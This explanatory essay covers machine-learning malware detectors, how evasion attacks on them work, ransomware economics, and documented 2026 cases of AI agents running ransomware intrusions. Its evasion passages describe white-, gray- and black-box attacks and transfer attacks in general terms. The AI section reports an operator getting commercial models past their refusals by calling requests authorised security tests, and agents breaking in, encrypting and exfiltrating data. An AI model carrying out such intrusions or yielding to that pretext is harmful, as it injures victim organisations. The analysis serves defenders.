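# Machine learning against ransomware and other cybercrime, and whether it is secure enough

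## How do learned detectors work, and what does it mean to evade one?

Malware is software written to harm or exploit the computer it runs on. Some of it steals passwords or card numbers, some sends spam, and some uses other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. Ransomware is malware that encrypts or steals data so that its operators can demand payment. To recognise malware before it does damage, many security products now rely partly on a learned detector, a model trained on labelled or normal examples that scores how likely something is to be malicious. Malware detection differs from most uses of machine learning in that the people who write the inputs have money at stake and want the model to be wrong.

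Several kinds of security product use learned detectors. Antivirus software assesses files, usually before they run. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records and assesses activity on a computer and can stop it. An intrusion detection system looks for attacks in network traffic or in activity on a computer. The entry for *intrusion detection system (IDS)* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as a service that warns of attacks in real time or nearly so. Some intrusion detection systems look for signs of known attacks. Others raise an alarm when activity departs from a model of normal activity, which can be learned from normal examples. How a learned detector works is easiest to see in a narrower task, deciding whether a Windows program is malicious.

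### Signatures, packing and the two kinds of analysis

The simplest test is a signature, a fixed pattern or hash that identifies known malware. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a whole file, so it identifies that exact file and practically no other. A pattern signature is looser. In YARA, a common format for such rules, an analyst lists sequences of bytes or text and writes a condition stating which must appear for the rule to match. Checking a file against thousands of rules takes very little time.

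Signatures only work on malware that somebody has already seen. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, pointed out that signatures are usually too specific to recognise a new program, even one that does the same things as an old one. Malware developers exploit this by producing many variants of each program. Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, put the number of malicious Windows programs at about seven million a week, counting uploads to online scanning services.

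Packing is an easy way to make a variant. It compresses or encrypts a program so that its code is hidden until it runs, when a small routine restores the original in memory. A signature written for the original code does not match the packed file. Legitimate developers also pack their software, to save space or deter copying, so a detector cannot treat packing as proof that a program is malicious.

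Static analysis examines an unknown program's file without running it. Dynamic analysis looks at what the program does when run, often in an isolated test environment, or sandbox. The main appeal of static analysis is that it can stop a program before it does anything. However, *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) notes that static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every possible program.

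Dynamic analysis gets round packing, since a packed program has to unpack itself before it can act. But it is slow, and Raff and colleagues listed other problems. Malware can sometimes detect the test environment and hide its malicious behaviour, and the environment may differ from the computers the malware was written for. Sandboxes also run each program for a limited time, so a program that waits long enough reveals nothing. *Trident* (2026) similarly notes that attackers can manipulate static features more easily, but that running programs safely takes time and a complex set-up.

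### Models that judge a file without running it

A Windows program is a file in the Portable Executable format. Headers near the start specify the type of machine the program needs, the size of its code and where execution begins. A table then lists the file's sections, which hold the code, the data, and resources such as icons. Another table lists the Windows functions the program uses, for instance to open a file or contact a server. Packing leaves traces in this structure. One common packer puts the compressed program in one section and adds an empty section to reserve memory for the unpacked program.

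Anderson and Roth turned such details into a standard set of features, EMBER, and published it with data from 1.1 million files. The features fall into eight groups. Five require software that can parse the format:

- general facts, such as the file's size and whether it carries a digital signature
- the contents of the headers
- the imported functions
- the exported functions, which the program offers to others
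- the name, size and entropy of each section

Entropy measures how evenly the byte values are spread, and it is high in compressed or encrypted data. The other three groups can be computed from any file. One counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. Another records which byte values occur in stretches of high or low entropy, measured with a 2,048-byte window that slides along the file. The last summarises the readable text, including how many strings look like file paths, web addresses or entries in the Windows registry, where the system stores settings.

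A model needs the same number of inputs for every file, but programs import anywhere from a few functions to thousands. EMBER handles this with the "hashing trick", in which a fixed formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots, and the model receives the slots. Unrelated names sometimes share a slot, which loses a little information. The original version of EMBER turned every file into a list of 2,351 numbers.

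The model that Anderson and Roth trained on these lists is a set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features (is the entropy of this section above some value? does the file import anything in slot 412?) that ends in a number. Boosting means building the trees one after another, each to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. Their model had 100 trees with up to 31 end points each. The score of a file is the sum of the trees' numbers, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

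p = 1 / (1 + e^−(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₀₀))

To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold above which the product calls a file malicious. That choice affects two rates. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. With the threshold at 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model detected about 93% of the malicious test files and flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign ones. Allowing a false positive rate of up to 1% raised detection above 98%. Because lowering the threshold increases both detection and false alarms, a detection rate means very little without the false positive rate.

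Those figures come from a dataset that Anderson and Roth, who built it, called relatively easy. The labeling made it easy. Because nobody can inspect a million programs by hand, they relied on existing antivirus products, labeling a file malicious if more than 40 of them flagged it and benign if none did, and leaving out the rest. The model therefore learned to reproduce the verdicts of older detectors on files about which they largely agreed. Anderson and Roth did test the model on files from later months than the training files. This matters because detectors lose accuracy as malware and benign software change after training, a problem called concept drift, and a test that mixes old and new files hides that loss.

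*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes EMBER as a widely used benchmark and standard definition of features. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) updated it in *EMBER2024*, which describes each file with 2,568 numbers. The additions include details of the digital signature, a search for 76 informative strings or patterns, and 88 features that record errors and warnings from the parsing software, which are useful because packed or altered malware often fails to parse properly.

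All of this depends on people deciding what to measure. Raff and colleagues tried to avoid that with MalConv, a network that takes the raw bytes of a file, up to about two million, and works in four steps.

1. It replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers. Feeding in the byte values themselves would imply that 116 and 117 mean nearly the same thing, which in a program they generally do not.
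2. It cuts the file into consecutive windows of 500 bytes, some 4,000 of them for the longest files, and applies 128 learned filters to each. A filter responds strongly to some kinds of content and weakly to others.
3. For each filter it keeps only the strongest response found anywhere in the file. If gₖ(wᵢ) is the response of filter k to window i, the network keeps hₖ = max over i of gₖ(wᵢ) and throws the rest away.
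4. A final layer turns the 128 surviving numbers into a score.

The third step is useful because the parts of a Windows program can be arranged in almost any order without changing what the program does, so the position of a suspicious fragment should not matter. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), MalConv pads files shorter than its input length with a special symbol and cuts off anything beyond that length in longer files.

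Early evidence makes it doubtful that learning from raw bytes beats using hand-made features. Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files behind their dataset, which took ten days on two graphics processors, compared with three hours for the trees. At a false positive rate below 0.1%, MalConv detected 92.2% of the malware, slightly less than the trees, which they had not tuned. Researchers have continued to develop raw-byte models, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces this work from MalConv to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One practical advantage of raw-byte models is that they can score a broken or deliberately malformed file on which feature extraction fails.

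### Models that judge behaviour

A sandbox runs a program and produces a report of the Windows functions the program called, the files it opened or changed, the registry entries it touched, and the servers it contacted. An emulator imitates Windows in software and produces a similar report using fewer computing resources, but programs crash in it more often. These reports are long texts, so the models that analyze them use many methods from language processing.

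*Nebula* (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) describes a representative detector. It first discards most of the report of a program's behaviour, keeping only four kinds of record: function calls with their arguments and results, file operations, network connections and registry access. It then replaces incidental details with placeholders, such as "public address" for a specific internet address and "user" for the name of a user's folder. Without this step, the model's vocabulary would be full of items that never recur. In the paper's data, even after some cleaning, only about 400 of more than 6,000 distinct file paths occurred more than once.

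The remaining text is split into short pieces called tokens and fed to a transformer. Its central operation, self-attention, relates each token to every other, so the output can depend on combinations of events that are far apart in the report. For example, listing a user's documents and overwriting a file are each ordinary, but a program that lists the documents and then overwrites them one after another looks a lot like ransomware. The output is again a probability.

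EDR software has a harder task because it watches programs on a computer in use and must decide within milliseconds, without waiting for a finished report. Trizna and colleagues left commercial antivirus and EDR products out of their comparison for that reason, and because vendors keep the behavioural parts of their products closed. Most published results on behaviour models therefore come from reports analysed after the programs have run.

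### One ransomware file through the layers

Vendors combine these methods in a layered pipeline, a sequence of detectors that usually starts with those that need the least computation. Each detector either decides the case or passes it to the next. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes in unusually exact detail how one file moved through such a pipeline. The account is old and comes from the vendor itself, but pipelines still generally work this way.

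At 11:17 on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, ransomware released that day and disguised as an update for Flash, a browser add-on. The antivirus software on the computer flagged the file as suspicious and sent a description of it to Microsoft's servers. Several models there also classified it as suspicious, but their scores were too low to block it, so the servers had the computer lock the file and upload it. Within seconds, a neural network analyzed the whole file and estimated an 81.6% probability that it was malware. Because the threshold for blocking was 90%, the computer released the file, and it ran.

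Meanwhile the servers ran their own copy in a sandbox. A second network, which combined the file's static features with the behaviour recorded there, gave a score of 90.7%, just over the threshold. When another customer downloaded the file at 11:31, the software blocked it at once, but nine machines had already run it. From then on the servers could recognise the file by its hash alone, so the fastest layer could detect it without repeating the slowest layer's analysis.

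A threshold of 80% would have saved the first victim, but Microsoft had set it higher to avoid blocking legitimate programs. It offered a stricter setting to customers who could tolerate more false alarms. Its current documentation describes a similar system with more parts: small models on the computer that return results within milliseconds, larger models on Microsoft's servers that examine full files within seconds, an emulator that unpacks programs, a sandbox, and monitoring of programs' behaviour after they start. Microsoft also says the product can briefly delay opening a file while the servers check it.

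*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes Gmail's pipeline, in which a signature check is followed by a learned model that identifies each file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner. The model doesn't judge whether files are malicious, but the pipeline's security still depends on it, because a scanner for PDF documents is of little use on a file of another type.

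### Why cost forces the design, and the two-threshold rule

Vendors publish few details of their pipelines, so academics build imitations. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) presents OBELISK, an imitation with three levels. The first level holds 236 signatures and an allowlist of hashes for 2,648 known Windows files. The second is a boosted-tree model that uses EMBER features. The third runs the program in an emulator and passes the resulting report to Nebula.

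The levels of analysis differ greatly in how long they take per file. Signature matching takes hundredths of a second, extracting the EMBER features about 0.26 seconds, and emulation about 8.1 seconds. For a million files, one machine would need three days to extract the features and about 94 days to run the emulation. Emulating every file is therefore impractical for anyone who scans attachments or downloads on a large scale.

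Putting the fastest detectors first does not solve this by itself. SLIFER, the earlier pipeline by some of the same researchers, stops as soon as any level raises an alarm, so malware tends to leave early. But most programs are benign, and a benign program that raises no alarm goes through every level and takes the full processing time. When Ponte and colleagues ran OBELISK this way, it needed at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the alternatives.

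The remedy is to let the static model acquit as well as convict. Let p be its score for a file, and choose a small number δ:

- if p ≤ δ, the file passes as benign and the analysis ends
- if p ≥ 1 − δ, the pipeline blocks the file as malicious
- if p lies in between, the file goes to the emulator

Ponte and colleagues tried values of δ from 0.0001 to about 0.037. At the top of that range, a file scoring 0.02 passes, one scoring 0.98 is blocked, and one scoring 0.60 goes on to the emulator. With δ at 0.0001, all three would go on, because the static model would decide only files with scores extremely close to 0 or 1. In the two-threshold versions they examined level by level, the static model decided about 80% of the test files and the signature level correctly decided about 13%, which left about 7% for the emulator.

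In these tests, accuracy improved when fewer files went on to the emulator. Detection fell when δ was very small and most files were emulated, because the behaviour model is the less accurate of the two. More thorough analysis provides different evidence, which is not always better. However, any malicious file that scores below δ leaves the pipeline before its behaviour is examined, so a wide benign zone gives an attacker a clear target.

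Pipelines must also handle files that a level cannot process because feature extraction fails or the emulator crashes. Academic studies often drop such files, but a product has to classify them. In the SLIFER experiments, Ponte and colleagues found it best to pass the file to the next level and, if every level failed, to label it benign. Labeling these files malicious would have caught somewhat more malware but sharply increased false alarms.

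### What counts as evasion

An evasion attack changes a malicious input, without breaking it, so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. The attacker has a program x with score p(x) above the threshold τ and looks for a program x′ that does the same harm and has p(x′) < τ. The attacker would aim for a lower score, p(x′) ≤ δ, under the two-threshold rule to avoid the emulator too.

Evasion leaves the detector unchanged. Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the resulting model makes errors, and an EDR killer disables or blinds endpoint security software during an intrusion. Criminals may prefer either to evasion, but these are different problems with different remedies.

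Most research on evasion began with images, where the attacker alters pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A program, by contrast, may not start if a few bytes are wrong. But nobody looks at the bytes, and Nasr and colleagues observed that a change of 100 bytes need not be more conspicuous than a change of 10. The attacker can therefore change as much as he likes, provided that the program still works. The Windows program format leaves room for this, since a file can contain material that has no effect on what the program does but that a static model still takes into account.

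How hard it is to find a suitable change depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by that knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate which changes will lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker may know which features the model uses but not what it learned from them.

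Black-box attackers have two main methods. One is to query the detector by submitting a file, looking at the answer, altering the file and trying again. NIST reports that recent query methods typically need fewer than a thousand attempts, though that figure is for classifiers in general. The other is a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the evasion on a substitute model and then uses it on the real one. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. It also gives the defender no warning, because the attacker submits only the finished file.

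A security product rarely fits either kind exactly. Ponte and colleagues defined four attackers for a layered pipeline. The weakest knows nothing of its contents and relies on transfer. The second has the signatures, the third has the static model, and the fourth has both. None of them has the behaviour model. These assumptions are plausible because vendors often install signatures and small models on customers' computers, where a patient attacker can extract them, and keep the expensive analysis on their own servers. Full white-box knowledge is sometimes realistic too. Google had published the file-type model that Gmail used, with the same parameters.

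Ponte and colleagues did not test query attacks on the complete pipeline, because waiting for the emulator at every attempt would have taken too long. They had hundreds of files and dozens of configurations to work through. A criminal with one ransomware program could make 500 attempts, at 8.1 seconds each, in a little over an hour. Time alone would therefore not stop him, though a real product might not let him make that many attempts unnoticed.

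### Secure enough for what?

Every learned detector in use can be fooled, and that is unlikely to change. Some cryptographic methods are proven unbreakable under stated conditions. NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that people adopt defences for them because they seem to work in practice. Better defences may narrow the gap, but the undecidability result rules out a perfect detector based on static analysis, whether learned or not.

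Locks and alarms are not perfect either, and people judge them by the trouble they cause a burglar. Nasr and colleagues take the same view of learned detectors. They argue that a defence should raise the adversary's cost until the model is no longer the weakest link, even if it remains vulnerable in theory. This suggests a yardstick: a detector is secure enough for a purpose when defeating it costs criminals more than the attack yields, or more than their other routes in. If C is the cost of evasion, V the expected yield of the attack and A the cost of the cheapest other route, the condition is

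C > min(V, A).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack on a company would bring in $50,000 on average, that evading its detector takes $2,000 worth of work, and that a stolen password that avoids this work costs $500. The detector passes the test because a sensible criminal will buy the password, but the company still loses its data. Passing because A is low shows only that the detector isn't the weakest defence, not that the defences as a whole are adequate. If the company then makes stolen passwords useless, A rises, and the unchanged detector may become the weakest defence.

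V depends on the purpose of the attack. A detector that makes evasion too expensive for someone who earns a few dollars from each infected home computer may not deter a group that expects millions from a hospital. C is harder to estimate, because laboratory studies usually report how often an attack succeeds and seldom how much skill and time it took. An attacker can also spread C over many victims. If one evasive file infects n machines before defenders learn to recognise it, the cost per machine is C/n. In the Bad Rabbit case, n was only nine among the customers Microsoft counted, because the sandbox verdict took just 14 minutes. A pipeline that misses the first copy of a file but learns quickly can therefore make evasion unprofitable for criminals who need many victims. It does much less against a ransomware crew that prepares one file for one large victim.

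## How does ransomware make money, and how have its operators changed?

The condition C > min(V, A) is useful only with real figures. From ransomware attacks, we can roughly estimate V, the yield of an attack, and A, the cost of another way in. Both have changed considerably since 2023.

### From a way in to a laundered ransom

Most large ransomware groups run a rental business called ransomware-as-a-service. Developers write the encrypting program and run the leak site, a website where the group names its victims and publishes their files. An affiliate rents these, carries out the break-in and gives the developers a share of the ransom. According to Unit 42's *Hospitality Hacks and Retail Reality Checks*, affiliates traditionally keep 70% to 80% of the ransom.

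The Gentlemen, a group that emerged in mid-2025, takes only 10% of each ransom. Outsiders know a lot about it because somebody hacked its systems and advertised the data for $10,000 in May 2026. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), which draws on part of the leaked chats, describes nine accounts, with one administrator at the centre. He builds the software, picks targets, hands them to teams of two or three and manages the payouts. He also seems to attack companies himself, since his contact ID appeared in four of the 29 campaigns Check Point could trace. Other members have specialised jobs, such as looking for vulnerable remote-access equipment or working through leaked passwords. When several affiliates work on the same victim, they split the remaining 90%.

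The group first gets into a network by guessing passwords, exploiting flaws in equipment connected to the internet, or paying an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells access to others. Once inside, the affiliates map the network, obtain administrator rights and try to disable the security software. They copy large amounts of data, often from backup systems, and only then start the encrypting program across the network.

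The data theft matters because a victim with good backups can restore its files without paying for a key, but backups can't stop criminals from publishing stolen data. LevelBlue, a security company, notes that such a victim may still face regulators, have to notify customers, and suffer damage to its reputation. Some criminals now skip encryption. In Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt*, 78% of the extortion cases from 2025 involved encryption, down from around 90% or more in earlier years. The other 22% had no encrypting program for a malware detector to find.

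Then the two sides negotiate. In one case from the leaked chats, The Gentlemen asked for $250,000 and settled for $190,000. Under the group's terms, the affiliates would keep $171,000 and the operator $19,000. A traditional developer would have taken between $38,000 and $57,000. The pressure can extend beyond the victim. The group used data stolen from a British software consultancy to attack a company in Turkey, then encouraged the Turkish company to consider suing the consultancy.

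Victims mostly pay in bitcoin, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). Bitcoin's ledger is public, so criminals have to obscure where the money came from before spending it. Professional launderers do much of this work for criminals of every kind. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) puts the illicit cryptocurrency laundered in 2025 at more than $82 billion, only about 1% of it from ransoms. Ransomware groups also rely on access brokers, hosting companies and other suppliers. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* argues that these suppliers are easier to disrupt than the groups because they protect their own operations less well.

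The partners cannot rely on each other either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* reports that "Azazel", an affiliate of the Gentlemen group, set up his own leak site and kept all the proceeds, including the operator's 10%.

### Fewer victims pay

The best estimates of ransomware income come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The SANS Institute explains that Chainalysis collects the criminals' payment addresses from ransom notes, dark-web posts and the firms that help victims, then adds up the payments sent to those addresses. Most of the figures below come from *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026). The 2024 payment rate comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

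| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments, first estimate | $813 million | $820 million |
| Total payments, revised | $892 million | expected to approach or exceed $900 million |
| Share of victims who paid | 63% | 28% |
| Median payment | $12,738 | $59,556 |

Ransomware payments were roughly flat in 2025, and well below the $1.1 billion of 2023, when first estimates for each year are compared. Chainalysis reports an 8% fall for 2025, but it compares its first estimate for 2025 with its revised estimate for 2024, and the totals always grow as analysts identify more addresses. Chainalysis raised its figure for 2022 by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

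Income stayed flat while the number of victims named on leak sites rose by 50%, because far fewer victims paid. The share who paid had already been falling, from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Chainalysis credits better incident response, pressure from regulators and police action against the groups. A firm that handles such incidents told Chainalysis that backups and EDR software also helped. Experts quoted in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* added that companies have learned that criminals often keep the data they promised to delete and that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again.

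The median payment nearly quintupled. Because the median is the middle payment, it rises when small payments disappear, even if individual ransoms don't grow. The Record attributes the rise to gangs concentrating on larger victims, whereas Corsin Camichel, who runs the tracking service eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs were going after small and medium-sized companies in volume. Both accounts could be right if the small companies mostly refused to pay.

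Multiplying the median payment by the share of victims who pay gives a crude V of about $16,700 per victim in 2025, up from roughly $8,000 in 2024. An affiliate on traditional terms would keep $11,700 to $13,300 of the 2025 figure. The true average is probably higher, since a few very large ransoms pull it above the median.

Network access costs far less than that. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime-prevention firm, told Chainalysis that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. It attributes the drop to a glut of cheap logins, many collected by malware that copies saved passwords (infostealers). Access with control over a whole company network still sells for more. This may explain why Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found asking prices rising on five criminal forums in late 2025, where sellers were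 concentrating on large organisations.

Chainalysis estimates that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, while ransomware groups took in about 58 times as much. The comparison is loose, because brokers also sell to each other and to other kinds of criminal, and many attacks involve no broker. Still, the two markets seem connected. In the 30 days after a day of unusually high income for brokers, ransom payments and leak-site posts about American victims were both above average.

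So A is low, at least for the first step. Access to a network costs a few hundred dollars, but the affiliate still has to get past any detectors running there. V is a poor measure of the damage to the victim. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of harm, which is about three times what all the ransomware groups Chainalysis tracks earned that year.

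### Why leak sites are a poor guide to the number of attacks

Comparitech, which tracks ransomware groups' announcements, counted 1,122 claimed attacks in November 2026, the highest monthly total so far, up from 1,040 in October. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that victims had confirmed only 74 of the November attacks by early December. The other claims may still be true, because confirmation takes time and many companies prefer to say nothing.

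Some claims are false, however. Bitdefender's threat report for February (2026) called a new group, 0APT, a hoax. Other groups repost old victims or copy names from rivals' sites, according to the incident-response firm Arete. *Nvidia ransom demand* (Naprys, 2026) reported that in November The Gentlemen started a countdown to the release of data supposedly stolen from the chipmaker Nvidia, without offering any proof of a break-in. Such an announcement benefits the group even if it is false, because it advertises the brand to affiliates.

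Leak sites also leave out many real victims. NetNewsLedger's *Exposed Aurora ransomware server reveals AI-assisted attacks, stolen credentials and crypto laundering* (2026) describes a server where an affiliate of the Aurora group left months of records. He had compromised more than 20 organisations, but only four later appeared on Aurora's site.

The number of victims that groups name also depends on how many pay. Groups name victims mainly to punish or pressure those who have not paid, so more posts may mean fewer payments, as SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* points out. If groups named only the victims who refused, 100 attacks would have produced 37 names in 2024, with 63% of victims paying, and 72 in 2025, with 28% paying. A 50% rise, from 37 names to about 55, would then have needed only 77 attacks in 2025, nearly a quarter fewer than the year before. The assumption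 is extreme, because groups also name some victims who go on to pay, but it shows that the 50% rise in claims during 2025 is compatible with no rise in attacks.

The antivirus company Kaspersky found that ransomware affected fewer organisations in 2025, but a vendor's figures depend on who its customers are, so this does not settle the matter either. A falling payment rate is a less likely explanation for the growth in 2026, because the rate would have to keep falling steeply. In ITPro's *The biggest change in ransomware* (2026), the data-protection company Cohesity reported that attacks in the third quarter were up 86% on a year earlier. It counted 109 active groups, 35 of them new.

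A new ransomware group may be run by experienced criminals. N0n, first seen in September, led Comparitech's November table with 124 named victims. That count can't show whether AI helped, though Comparitech's head of data research took the group's rapid rise as a demonstration of what AI does for such groups. The Gentlemen also looked like newcomers in 2025, but Unit 42 cites reports that its operators had probably spent months as affiliates of Qilin, an established group.

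### More skill, or more help?

People who call ransomware crews "more sophisticated" may mean that they are more skilled, that they work faster, that they attack more victims at once, or that beginners can now join in. AI could bring about the last three changes without making crews more skilled, and the cases documented in 2026 mostly fit that pattern.

The best known example is JadePuffer. Clark (2026), who leads threat research at the security company Sysdig, presented it in *JADEPUFFER* on 1 July as the first documented ransomware operation run from end to end by a language model. The model broke into a server used for building AI applications, collected passwords there, and attacked its real target, a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The attack involved more than 600 distinct pieces of code, full of comments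 explaining why each step came next. People seldom write such comments in commands they will use only once.

Clark's strongest evidence is the way the model handled failure. It created an administrator account but could not log in. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent a fix that removed the broken account, created the password differently and added a check that the new method worked. The next login succeeded. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the correction.

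The extortion was botched. The program displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the data. The bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from developers' documentation, but it belongs to a working wallet. Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled the wallet or the model had reproduced the address from its training data. The code also contained a statement that the victim's data had been copied elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this.

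Whether JadePuffer was fully automated is in dispute. Clark later clarified that a person had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the first credentials, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes an analyst who objected to the label because a human still directed the model, and who thought that human looked unskilled. Much of the disagreement is about where an operation begins. Clark's evidence of automation is good for the stretch from the break-in to the ransom note, but JadePuffer was not fully automated if the operation includes choosing the victim and preparing the attack.

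An intrusion into British schools from 10 to 19 September 2026 mixed the two kinds of work more evenly. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, written for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu traced the intrusion to an affiliate of a group called 3AM. The attacker linked the separate networks of several schools, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported.

Baciu inferred the use of AI mainly from timing. When a command failed, the next version arrived 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it changed one detail or everything. A person would normally take longer to rewrite a whole command. But moving on to a new task took minutes, as if someone were reading the results and deciding what to do. Baciu concluded that a person probably set the tasks while a model handled the retries. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it could not identify the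 model or rule out that someone was copying commands back and forth by hand. The attacker used familiar methods and, apart from the encrypting program, relied on tools built into Windows and a few that anyone can download.

More direct evidence comes from criminals who left their own servers open. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) reported an AI-driven operation by affiliates of those two groups. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) says the operation was spread over seven servers, which also held 46 builds of encrypting programs. The 8,257 exposed messages came from 133 sessions with commercial AI models, and the operation targeted an estimated 62 organisations. SOCRadar called the arrangement "AI-executed, human-approved". According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents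 to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step. If a model refused a request, he presented it as an authorised security test.

Even so, password reuse helped the operators more than anything else, including AI. In one case, a single password worked for the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security management. According to their own logs, the operators had mixed results against EDR products.

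A server belonging to another Gentlemen affiliate points to less human involvement. ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla*, a Finnish report on research by the news site Cybernews, says he typically gave an AI agent the address of a company's code server and a working login. The agent adapted its scripts to the company and copied out the data, and the affiliate did not encrypt anything. The agent could work on several companies at once, and the server held data from more than 30. AI also went through the stolen files and estimated how large a ransom the victim might pay.

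This may well be the same man as Azazel, who also raided code servers and connected an AI assistant to the machines he had compromised. Cybernews stressed how little the human did, whereas CloudSEK, which investigated Azazel, judged one of his attacks to be well above the usual standard for affiliates. Both accounts could be true of one man, because skilled criminals can use AI too, and may get more out of the same model.

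CloudSEK also found the servers of the Aurora affiliate, who used an AI coding assistant to plan his attacks, and of a Rhysida affiliate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* reports that AI agents handle operational tasks while people decide on targets, scope and anything sensitive. Most of these cases show the same division of labour. But all the servers were found because their owners were careless, and more careful criminals may use AI differently.

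Clark found nothing novel in JadePuffer's techniques, and Baciu found nothing novel in 3AM's tools. The evidence for greater speed is stronger than the evidence for greater skill, though it mostly concerns retries. Defenders can no longer count on an intruder spending an hour puzzling over an error message.

AI could let attackers target more companies, mainly because it costs so little. Cybernews estimated from the server's logs that the AI model cost between $0.40 and $4 per targeted company, excluding servers and bought logins. Even the higher figure is under 1% of the average price of network access. Once the work after the break-in costs almost nothing, small companies that were not worth an affiliate's time become worth attacking, even if most of them refuse to pay.

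Lower entry barriers are also plausible, but less well documented. Clark writes that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to the cost of running an agent. His case only partly supports this, because it shows that someone without much expertise can destroy a company's data, but a lasting extortion business also needs victims to believe that paying will get their files back. Criminals' interest in AI is growing. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, counted 38 posts about AI on dark-web forums in December 2025 and nearly 1,500 in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The ‘year of AI’* (2026). However, these posts are only advertisements and talk, and Halcyon sells protection against what they advertise.

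Surveys by vendors need even more caution. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by Semperis, a security company, in which 84% of the ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI. It is hard to see how most of them could know, since even Bitdefender's investigators, who analysed the 3AM intrusion command by command, could only infer that a model was involved. In the same survey, 59% said they had paid at least once, about twice Chainalysis's rate for 2025. Part of the gap may arise because 69% of the victims had suffered several successful attacks and a single payment was enough to count.

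The change in C may matter most for the yardstick. Finding a version of a program that evades detection takes many attempts, and AI has made those attempts easier. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a criminal with links to ransomware who had already used AI agents to test malware against commercial security products.

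## Did cybercrime push defenders towards machine learning?

Criminals were testing malware against security products long before AI agents could do it for them. According to Microsoft, criminals usually build a new version, test it offline against antivirus programs, and adjust it until none of them flags it. They then start the campaign with a file that no product blocks, and the vendors have to catch up. Some criminals sell this testing as a service.

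Cybercrime was part of the reason defenders adopted machine learning, but the research began before most malware made any money, and other pressures also pushed vendors towards it.

### Why signatures cannot keep up

Because a signature is based on a known sample, criminals can evade it by using software to repack their malware for every victim at almost no cost. In May 2017, a network of hijacked computers was distributing the Jaff ransomware in five million emails an hour, each with a unique attachment, according to Digitalisation World's *Malware is faster and stealthier than ever*.

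Measurements from that period show that a typical malware file circulated only briefly. In its 2015 data breach report, the telecoms company Verizon found that 70% to 90% of malware samples were unique to one organisation, according to Palo Alto Networks' *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report DBIR Insights from Unit 42*. A later edition of the yearly report, which included data from Palo Alto Networks, found that 99% of malware hashes were seen for 58 seconds or less. Stewart (2017), in *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place*, a talk on Microsoft's detectors, reported that 96% of malware turned up only once.

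These figures understate how useful signatures are, because they count distinct files, while customers care about how often they are attacked. In Stewart's data, threats seen only once accounted for 55% of all encounters, and threats seen more than 1,000 times for 26%. Once written, signatures can stop most encounters with these common threats. Ponte and colleagues note that Apple, Bitdefender, Microsoft and CrowdStrike still document signature matching in their products.

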